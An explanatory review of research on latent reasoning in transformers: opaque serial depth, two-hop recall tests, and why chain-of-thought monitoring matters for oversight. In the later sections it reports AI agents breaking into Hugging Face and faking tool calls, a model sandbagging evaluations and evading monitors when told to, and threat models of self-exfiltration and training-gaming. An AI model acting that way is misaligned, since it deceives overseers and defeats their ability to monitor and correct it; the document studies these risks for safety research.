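# How many reasoning steps language models can complete in one forward pass without written reasoning

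## Forward passes, layers and what counts as a reasoning step

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It adds that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. Many current models write out long stretches of reasoning this way before they give an answer. How much they can work out without writing any reasoning matters for oversight, because people can read written reasoning but mostly cannot interpret the numbers inside the network.

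*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) opens with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it requires two facts, that the performer is John Lennon and that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. A model with room to write can state these facts one at a time, but models often fail when they must answer immediately, even when they can answer each half of the question on its own.

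Balesni and colleagues changed one line of the prompt between their two experimental conditions, asking the model to answer either "step by step" or "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer and can read back. A direct answer has no such text before it, visible or hidden, so any reasoning behind it has to happen in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

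### Up through the layers, rightward along the text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. At any point in the stack, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the layers below have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What one layer adds stays available to all the layers above it unless one of them cancels it out.

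After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to these scores. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and each forward pass goes through all of them, however hard the question is.

The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Attention carries information between tokens by taking it from the vectors of earlier tokens and adding it to the vector of a later one. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token has access only to itself and earlier tokens. Attention in layer 10 can use only what the first nine layers have put into the vectors. Information can therefore move only to later layers or later tokens, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe as "up" and "right" in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through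 Opaque Serial Depth*.

A single pass can therefore answer the Lennon question only if the network stores the fact about who performed "Imagine" in an earlier layer than the fact about Lennon's marriage. Suppose the first fact is stored around layer 20 and the second around layer 10. By the time the network has identified Lennon, layer 10 has already run, and the pass cannot return to it. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a network scattered its facts evenly over its layers, the order would be right about half the time, and more often if it stored some facts in several places.

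The same restriction applies when the early result belongs to a different token. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate it with a story about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. They cite work by Lepori and colleagues showing that in Gemma 2 9B, the vector for "bank" stays ambiguous between river and money in the shallow layers and settles on the river only in deeper layers. In the paper's diagram this happens at layer 6, so layers 1 to 5 of every later token cannot use the settled meaning. A question about whether the bank has an ATM can therefore trigger the wrong association before the right one is available. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got this question wrong, first treating the bank as a riverside and then calling an ATM there highly likely. Newer models make the mistake much less often, though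 information still follows the same routes through the network.

### The way back to the first layer

Written text gets around the problem. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input to the next forward pass, so every layer can use it, including the one that stores whom he married. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in an ordinary transformer, the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. A computation with more dependent steps than the layers can complete in one forward pass therefore has to put some intermediate results in writing.

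Each written token gives the model back only one choice from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a vector inside a large model can have tens of thousands of entries. Written steps and layers are also not simply interchangeable. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer with a single layer needs at least k written tokens to follow a chain of k lookups in its input, unless the layer grows with the length of that input.

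Some newer designs can also pass information back to earlier layers without writing it as text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the final vector back into the first layer without turning it into a word, and the full-bandwidth transformer passes vectors back alongside its text. In such models, the number of layers no longer limits the length of unwritten reasoning. Developers do not always publish which design they use. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that figure counts all computation between one written token and the next, it is consistent with a moderate amount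 of looping but rules out a very long opaque recurrence.

Even in an ordinary transformer, an answer longer than one token takes more than one forward pass, because the network runs once for each token it produces. If "Yoko Ono" is two tokens, the second pass has "Yoko" in its input. That hardly matters here, since a model that can produce "Yoko" has already solved the problem. It matters more for a long number or a list of moves, where the first part of the answer can serve as an intermediate result for the rest. For their main data set, Balesni and colleagues chose names of people and cities that are single tokens for Llama 3, one of the models they tested. They give convenience as the reason, but the choice also means that Llama 3 produces each direct answer in one pass.

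### Serial work and parallel work

A forward pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic, most of it in parallel, but it can do relatively few steps in sequence. Adding eight numbers, say 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, illustrates the difference.

One way is to keep a running total: 3 plus 1 is 4, plus 4 is 8, plus 1 is 9, and so on up to 31. This takes seven additions, and each is a serial step because it needs the result of the one before. The other way is to add in pairs. Four people could do the first round at the same time and get 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two of them could then add those results in pairs to get 9 and 22, and one last addition gives 31. This still takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the additions within a round don't depend on each other. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 serial steps with a running total, but only ten rounds in pairs. In general, n numbers take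 log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same pairing to work out how deep a network's computation is.

Pairing works because regrouping a sum does not change it, but many problems cannot be regrouped this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, many blanks follow directly from the printed numbers, so ten people could fill in ten blanks at once. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra people would mostly have to wait. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding processors speeds up only the stack.

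Some questions that need two facts require recalling them in order, while others don't. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model has to find the age (86) before it can look up the element (radon). He also asks for sums, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Here a model can recall both numbers at once and then add them. Models were a fair amount better at adding several recalled facts than at following a chain of the same length, although the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

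A network can also answer a two-step question without waiting for the result of the first step. If its training text said that Yoko Ono was married to the singer of "Imagine", it may have stored the combined fact and need only one lookup. Answering correctly this way, without two-step reasoning, is a shortcut. Much of the effort in designing these tests goes into ruling shortcuts out.

### The task defines the step

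Studies of latent reasoning report results in steps, but the meaning of "step" differs between them. In tests of factual recall, a step is a hop, meaning one lookup in a chain where each lookup needs the result of the one before. In tests of state tracking, where a model works out the state of something after a series of changes, a step may be a swap, such as exchanging two cups on a table. In chess, a step is a ply, which is one move by one player.

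These units do not convert into each other. Swaps can be combined in pairs, as additions can, because two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the cups. A network could therefore combine eight swaps in three rounds, so a model that handles eight swaps may do no more serial work than one that handles three hops. Each ply usually involves parallel work, because there are many legal moves to consider. A player who has seen the pattern before may also find the first move of a five-ply combination without calculating all five plies, so a model may compute fewer steps than the puzzle's solution contains.

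None of the units corresponds to one layer either, so a model with 96 layers cannot necessarily complete 96 reasoning steps. One hop can take several layers, since earlier research suggests that transformers store a fact mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. A single layer can do many unrelated things at once for every token in the input. It is also unclear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an operation that merely rescales the vector should count as a layer of its own, and whether attention should count as deeper than a plain matrix multiplication. Sheffield and colleagues raise the same question about new architectures, and both groups replace the layer count with a formal measure of depth.

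### Could compute, learns, does

Much of the apparent disagreement about how many steps fit into a forward pass comes from people answering different questions.

One question, which mathematicians study, is what a network of this shape could compute if someone could freely set its weights by hand. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), for instance, proves that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that it otherwise could not. Results like this hold for a class of problems as the inputs grow. Liu and colleagues point out that a problem can be serial in its worst cases even though most instances that occur in practice have a parallel solution. They also distinguish the architecture from the model, which they define as the architecture plus the procedure for running it. The same network has different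 limits depending on whether it must answer immediately or can write first.

A network may have enough layers for a solution that training never finds. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for certain state-tracking problems with n updates, but Mozer and colleagues stress that the proof only establishes that suitable weights exist and leaves open whether a model would learn them. Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts in separate documents. The models could repeat each fact, but did no better than chance when a direct answer required combining two of them. They often succeeded when one of the two was an ordinary fact from their original training. The networks had the same layers in both cases, so the number of layers cannot explain the difference. Training can also fit more reasoning into one pass without changing the architecture.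 Sheffield and colleagues cite a method that trains a model to do several steps of its former chain of thought this way.

How well a trained model answers without written reasoning also depends on the prompt. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, on two-hop questions, and it got 17% right. With the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted between the question and the answer, the same model got 31% right, so testing only the plain prompt would have underestimated its accuracy by nearly half. The numbers carried no information about the question. Filler tokens like these give the network more room for parallel work without adding written reasoning.

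A model's success is much easier to interpret than its failure. If a model answers correctly without written reasoning and the test rules out shortcuts, then the architecture allows the computation and the model has learned some way to do it. A failure may be due to the prompt, the way the model learned its facts, or the depth of the network, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

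## How much step-by-step computation the architecture allows

A network's design limits how much it can compute in sequence during one forward pass, regardless of what the network has learned. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this limit using circuit depth, so they don't have to decide what counts as a layer. Circuit depth comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs.

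A circuit is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter along wires and pass through gates, and no wire leads back to an earlier gate. In this version, a gate either applies a function to a single number or combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so with one processor per gate, the depth determines how long the calculation takes.

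Many circuits can compute the same function. The function's circuit depth is the depth of the shallowest one within a size limit. Without that limit, a huge table listing the output for every combination of inputs could replace a long calculation, and its depth would be no greater than the number of inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by requiring that the number of gates grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of network parameters (the values set during training).

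### Nine operations in a row

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Neurons in the hidden layers then apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer has only one input, so it does one multiplication and one ReLU. All four neurons work at the same time, so the layer has a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights (depth 1), adds the four products in pairs (depth 2) and applies ReLU (depth 1), for a depth of 4. The output neuron does the same multiplication and addition but has no ReLU, so its depth is 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

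This network does 47 operations, at most nine of which have to happen one after another. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two. The depth would rise from 9 to 25, while the number of operations would rise from 47 to more than two million. Widening a network therefore mostly adds operations that can run in parallel.

### From one readable token to the next

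Oversight depends partly on how much a model can compute between points that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this as opaque serial depth. They mark some points in the computation as interpretable, find the circuit depth of the function that computes each marked point from earlier ones, and take the largest of these depths. In an ordinary transformer, they mark every token of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

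The result can depend heavily on which points in the computation count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied a Google DeepMind model that revises a whole block of text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Its opaque serial depth was 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the vectors it passes between rounds count as opaque, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. Reducing those vectors to a few likely tokens per position did not hurt the model's performance, which supports the lower figure.

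### The depth of real models

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound, though, and the network's own wiring is such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it to work out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
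|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In 22 of the 1B model's 26 layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 sequential operations. The other four layers can attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and contribute 181 each. Turning the input token into a vector and the last vector into scores adds 48, for a total of 4,490. Much of this depth comes from sums. Multiplying a vector by a matrix, for instance, means adding up 1,152 products, which takes 11 rounds of addition. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations to the whole pass.

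For a transformer with L layers, vectors of D entries and a text of T tokens, depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. It has 2.4 times as many layers, and most of the other added parameters make the layers wider.

Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of the same 1B model as 1,954, less than half of the other figure. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can therefore do several small operations at once, or take in four of Gemma's 16-bit numbers where the other method allows two. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

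depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each token's vector, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes that the feed-forward part is four times as wide as the vectors and that attention covers the whole text.

For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (2¹³), processing a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth. Doubling the width would add only 320, and doubling the length of the text would add only 80.

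### Slow growth and some exceptions

Across models with public weights, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token. At that rate, 27 times the parameters would give 2.4 times the depth, close to the figure for Gemma 3. They combine this with a fivefold yearly increase in training compute and a rule that active parameters should grow as the square root of that compute. From these, they project that depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years, though developers could add layers faster. By their count, no open-weight model that writes a chain of thought has so far had a depth above 17,000.

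Two recent models have much more depth per layer than the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 sequential operations, for a total of 12,200. But the procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can hardly be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these operations as depth as a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a different form of attention that carries information along the text in a running memory. They still think this depth is less worrying than the same amount from stacked layers.

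It is also unclear how depth changes in mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, because their software gave a depth of 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter design with 28 layers. Engels and colleagues later applied the same software to Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model, against 13,750 for the ordinary 31B model. The earlier result came from a single design and a text of only 512 tokens, so it was weak support for a general rule. (The software uses the stricter gates and overshot the hand calculations for Gemma 3 by about 28%, so these figures are not comparable with the limit of 17,000.)

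### What mathematicians have proved

The theorems about transformers concern networks with a fixed number of layers and inputs of increasing length. Their conclusions depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the number of bits grows with log n, where n is the input length, and proved that a circuit of constant depth can then do everything the transformer does in one pass, provided its gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. With gates that take only two inputs, like the ones above, the circuit's depth grows in proportion to log n.

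*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* makes the stricter assumption that each number has a small, fixed number of bits, however long the input is. In that case, a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can replace the transformer, and such circuits cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, however, and vectors whose width grows with log n, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, whatever the circuit's depth.

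Some problems probably need the extra depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. A computer can solve this problem in a reasonable number of steps, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with log n can. Nobody has proved those conjectures, and even if they are true, they don't imply a particular number of steps at which an 80-layer model must fail.

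### Thousands of operations, far fewer reasoning steps

Each of the 6,880 sequential operations in the example above is something like adding two numbers, so the model cannot do 6,880 steps of reasoning in one pass. One layer performs 86 of these operations in sequence. If recalling one fact took four layers, it would use 344 operations, and the model's 80 layers would allow at most 20 recalls in a row. Reaching 20 would also require each fact to be stored in the layers where the model needs it.

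The number also depends on what is counted as one operation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger that a forward pass of GPT-3 involves about 400 serial operations. Sheffield and colleagues' approximation gives about 8,000 for the same model. Both can be reasonable, because Roger's count, at only about four operations per layer, groups more computation into each operation. Depth figures are therefore most useful for comparing models measured by the same method.

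An upper bound is also a poor guide to what a network does. Training may leave much of the available depth unused, and some of it may go to housekeeping, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Proving that a model can't do a task in one pass would require showing that the task needs more depth than the model has, and complexity theory has no such proofs for realistic tasks. In remarks quoted in the post on Astra, Geoffrey Irving says experts on circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to be of much use. He calls a depth in the hundreds, which probably means hundreds of layers, a "fake bound".

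### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer has to leave intermediate results in its chain of thought during a long serial computation, so someone who reads it has a chance to notice what the model is doing. They write that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". A task is hard in this sense only if it needs many steps in sequence. A task that requires a lot of knowledge but few serial steps may need no written reasoning.

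Sheffield and colleagues expect many of the most dangerous things a model could do to be hard in this way. Their examples include setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside an AI company and deliberately performing well in training to gain power later. A model could consider many plans in parallel, but it would probably still have to pick one, find the problems with it and revise it.

There is some evidence that monitoring works when models have to write out their reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two sets of stress tests on tasks that models could do well only by reasoning in writing, and the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor without doing worse at the task. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also report that reading chains of thought has been effective at detecting misbehaviour, but they warn that it may not remain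 so if training changes or models are scaled up further. Chains of thought can also help people work out what happened after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026) that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

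The depth argument establishes that intermediate results have to pass through the text, but people may still be unable to understand them. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, transformers can in principle hide computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no reader could detect it. Chains of thought stay readable mostly because models learn to write from human text, so their words tend to keep their usual meanings. Later training that rewards correct answers can weaken this, since it favours whatever text helps the model reach the answer. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave such changes out of their proposed measure, opaque serial depth, so that developers can calculate it before they train a model. A model whose chain of thought has turned into gibberish therefore still has a low opaque serial depth.

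Researchers can check for hidden content in a chain of thought by paraphrasing it. If the model relies on anything other than the ordinary meaning of its words, the paraphrase should remove that content and the model should do worse. Sheffield and colleagues describe a related experiment by Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview. Training a base model on Mythos's reasoning improved its performance about as much as training it on paraphrases of that reasoning. This suggests that most of the useful content was in the ordinary meaning, though a model that rarely hid its reasoning could still pass this test.

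The argument also doesn't cover reasoning short enough to fit into a single pass, and evading oversight may take less hidden reasoning than a complete plan would. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents faked calls to their software tools. The post on Astra argues that a model might need only enough hidden reasoning to devise a trick like this, which it could then use to hide the rest of its thinking. Its author guesses that a model with twice GPT-4's depth couldn't devise a robust version, but that one with 10 or 20 times the depth might.

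### The case of GPT-6 Astra

These questions became practical at the start of September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and adding more loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post on Astra presents this as reassuring and points out that a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

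The statement leaves Astra's relative depth uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-4, and GPT-4 may not be the best comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They project that even a doubling would equal three or four years of ordinary growth. Greenblatt also pointed out that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and may be able to raise it easily. Huginn, an academic looped model, works with 64 loops even though it rarely ran that many in training. Whether a model of Astra's size would benefit from so many is unknown.

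Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text and takes this to mean that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This conclusion fits the depth argument, but it depends on the testers' ability to recognise hidden reasoning.

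It is not clear how much of the decline comes from the new architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with extra depth being a significant cause. Pachocki said on X that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture, which he explained a few days later in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He also attributes part of the decline to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because it makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". If he is right, models can do more in a single pass even when its depth stays the same, and only tests without written reasoning would reveal the improvement.

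## How a test keeps written reasoning and shortcuts out

Researchers can treat a score on direct answers as evidence about a single forward pass only after making sure that the model wrote no reasoning, had all the information it needed to combine, and could not have reached the answer by a shortcut.

### Making the model answer at once

The simplest method is to tell the model not to reason, as Balesni and colleagues did in their prompts. Models don't always comply, so researchers often add examples to the prompt, each a question followed immediately by its answer. Balesni and colleagues used the same 20 examples for every test question in their experiments with invented facts.

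Researchers have more control over open-weight models because they can run them themselves. Balesni and colleagues restricted these models to tokens that belonged to valid answers. They also checked that correct responses did not contain the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two hops. In the question about "Imagine", the bridge entity is John Lennon, and a response that names him before answering "Yoko Ono" contains a written reasoning step.

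A task can be designed so that its answer is short. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph with several branches leading away from a start node, and named a target at the end of one branch. They asked only for the first node on the path to the target. A model that has found this node only has to follow the branch from there, so writing out the rest of the path would add little to the test.

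Researchers testing closed models depend on the provider's settings to keep written reasoning out. Xu and colleagues set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to "none", which switches off its hidden reasoning text, but nobody outside the company can check what happens on its servers. If a model were looped, the setting would presumably not switch off its extra loops. Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series out of their tests because it isn't always possible to suppress their chain of thought.

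Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt got around this by writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue it. He also gave it 20 worked examples, which made it reason much less often. He sent his requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it.

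Gemini could still have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. Greenblatt limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for useful reasoning, and found that a much higher limit did not substantially change the scores. Gemini also scored at or barely above chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easier. He puts the probability that hidden reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10%.

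Visible text is easier to rule out. Greenblatt accepted only the answer itself, so a full sentence that restated part of the question before the right name would have counted as wrong. He allowed a few fixed openings such as "answer:", but the models almost never used them.

### Checking that the model knows the parts

A model that doesn't know who performed "Imagine" will fail the question about the performer's spouse, however well it combines facts. Balesni and colleagues therefore also asked the two single-hop questions separately. In their tests on real-world facts, they scored a model only on the two-hop questions for which it knew both parts.

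Greenblatt checked his data set as a whole with Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. He treats that 96.8% as the ceiling for direct answers. Both checks used only this one recent model, so older models may score lower partly because they don't know some of the facts.

When a test requires a rule instead of facts, letting the model write is a good way to check that it can apply the rule. Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path backwards in writing, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead. Difficulty learning the rule therefore can't explain why they failed on much shorter paths without writing.

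Even a model that passes a single-hop check may not have stored the fact in a form it can use in a chain. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on made-up facts, along with two-hop questions that used only some of them. The model learned all the facts. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model kept failing no matter how long it was trained. Further training of the upper layers on single facts, with no two-hop examples, greatly improved its answers, so the failures were not due to a lack of depth.

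### Right answers without the steps

The simplest shortcut is to guess a common answer. If half the answers in a test are "the United States", a model can get half of them right without recalling anything. Greenblatt chose question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He did the same for the intermediate values, since a model that guesses the first result correctly has to complete only one hop.

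Greenblatt linked facts that people have no reason to mention together, so that a model was unlikely to have stored the combined fact in training. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Few texts are likely to mention him alongside rubidium.

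Balesni and colleagues went further by putting their invented facts in separate training documents. One document states that Russ is married to Hay, and another states that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No document connects Russ with Showing, so a model can reliably name the city where Russ's spouse was born only by combining the two facts. When the researchers instead put both facts in the same document, models had some success with direct answers. But as the researchers point out, training on such a document can teach the model to associate Russ with Showing directly, which is the problem the invented facts were supposed to solve.

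Some phrases that look like a hop are practically names. Greenblatt's example is "17th US president", which is used so often in text for Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. A question about the day of the month on which the 17th president was born is then closer to one hop than two.

Other questions can be answered from only part of their wording. To find them, Balesni and colleagues removed either the starting entity or the first relation and asked again. Without its first relation, the question about "Imagine" becomes "Who is the spouse of Imagine?", and a model might still reply "Yoko Ono" because the song and the name often appear together. They excluded questions that a model got right in this reduced form. This conservative filter probably also removes some questions that the model could have answered by real two-hop reasoning.

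The number of steps in a question's wording is only an upper limit on the number it requires. *CLEVR* (2016), a test of questions about images, represents each question as a small program. It also cut each program down to the shortest version that still gave the right answer. On one large group of questions, accuracy appeared unrelated to the length of the original programs, but errors increased with the length of the shortened ones. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) studied questions that come with paragraphs to read and found that 35% of those built around a bridge entity needed only one hop, although both hops might have been necessary if the paragraphs had been more misleading.

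Xu and colleagues made all branches in their graphs the same length, so nothing near the start node distinguishes the right branch. They also left out branches of only two nodes, because the correct first node is then directly connected to the target, and a model can find it by looking for the target in the list of connections and copying its neighbour.

### The compositionality gap

A score on two-hop questions means little without the scores on the single-hop questions that make them up. Press and colleagues introduced a measure for this, the compositionality gap. Balesni and colleagues describe it as the fraction of two-hop questions for which a model can answer both single-hop questions but fails to combine the facts.

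Suppose a model answers 90% of the first hops and 80% of the second hops correctly, but only 40% of the two-hop questions when it must answer directly. If its failures on the two hops are independent, it answers both hops correctly for 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions. Out of 100 two-hop questions, it therefore fails 28 because it lacks at least one of the facts and 32 despite having both. It combines the facts in 40 of the 72 cases where it has both, or about 56% of the time.

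Researchers report this shortfall in different ways. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the share of questions for which the model gets both parts right separately and subtract its score on the combined questions, which would give 32 percentage points here. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chains two school maths problems and subtracts the product of the separate accuracies from the combined score, which would give −32 points. The gap is 44% of the questions for which the model knows both facts.

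The 72% is only an estimate, because failures are often not independent. A model that can name an obscure singer's spouse may also be more likely to give the spouse's birthplace correctly. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, the model could get both facts right for 70% to 80% of questions, so it could be combining them successfully in 50% to 57% of those questions. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by testing both parts of each question, as *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) does for questions such as when someone's friend was born.

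That calculation also assumes that all 40 correct answers came from questions where the model knew both facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions after answering both parts correctly, but also that they sometimes answered a two-hop question correctly without answering both parts correctly. If the model in the example got 10 of its 40 correct answers without knowing both facts, it would have combined known facts in only 30 of 72 cases, or 42%.

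*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that the product rule also assumes the model is as likely to solve each part within the combined question as on its own. The rule also fails if the model gets several attempts. Suppose the model solves each of two parts half the time. It then has a 25% chance of solving both in one attempt, and a 1 − 0.75² = 43.75% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. If the parts are tested separately with two attempts each, the model has a 75% chance of solving each at least once, and the product is 56.25%. A test that allows retries on the parts can therefore show a gap between the product and the combined result even when combining the parts adds no difficulty.

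A gap doesn't necessarily come from the lack of written reasoning either. The questions in *AgentCoMa* combine a common-sense choice with one arithmetic operation, such as working out which tools are electrical and then counting them. DeepSeekR1 8B, one of the models that Alazraki and colleagues tested, wrote out its reasoning and still scored very close to the example above. It got 90.6% of the first steps and 80.6% of the second steps right, and got both right for 72.2% of the questions, but it answered only 34.4% of the combined questions correctly. To find out how much of a gap comes from answering directly, researchers therefore have to ask the same model the same questions with a chain of thought as well. If the model in the example rose from 40% to 70% with a chain of thought, nearly all of its gap would come from the direct format.

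Grading errors may account for part of a composition gap. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested mathematical reasoning and found a gap on 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. Another language model reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading or format errors, such as correct answers that the grading software could not read. With those cases excluded, the gap still affected 24–37% of the families.

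### Correcting for guesses

In a multiple-choice test, some correct answers are lucky. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and picks at random from k options for the rest. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)/k, which rearranges to

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

By this formula, a model that scores 60% with two options, 40% with four or 28% with ten knows 20% of the answers. If all the questions in the earlier example had four options, the formula would lower the single-hop scores from 90% and 80% to 87% and 73%, and the expected two-hop score from 72% to 64%. The observed two-hop score would drop from 40% to 20%, so the gap would grow from 32 points to 44.

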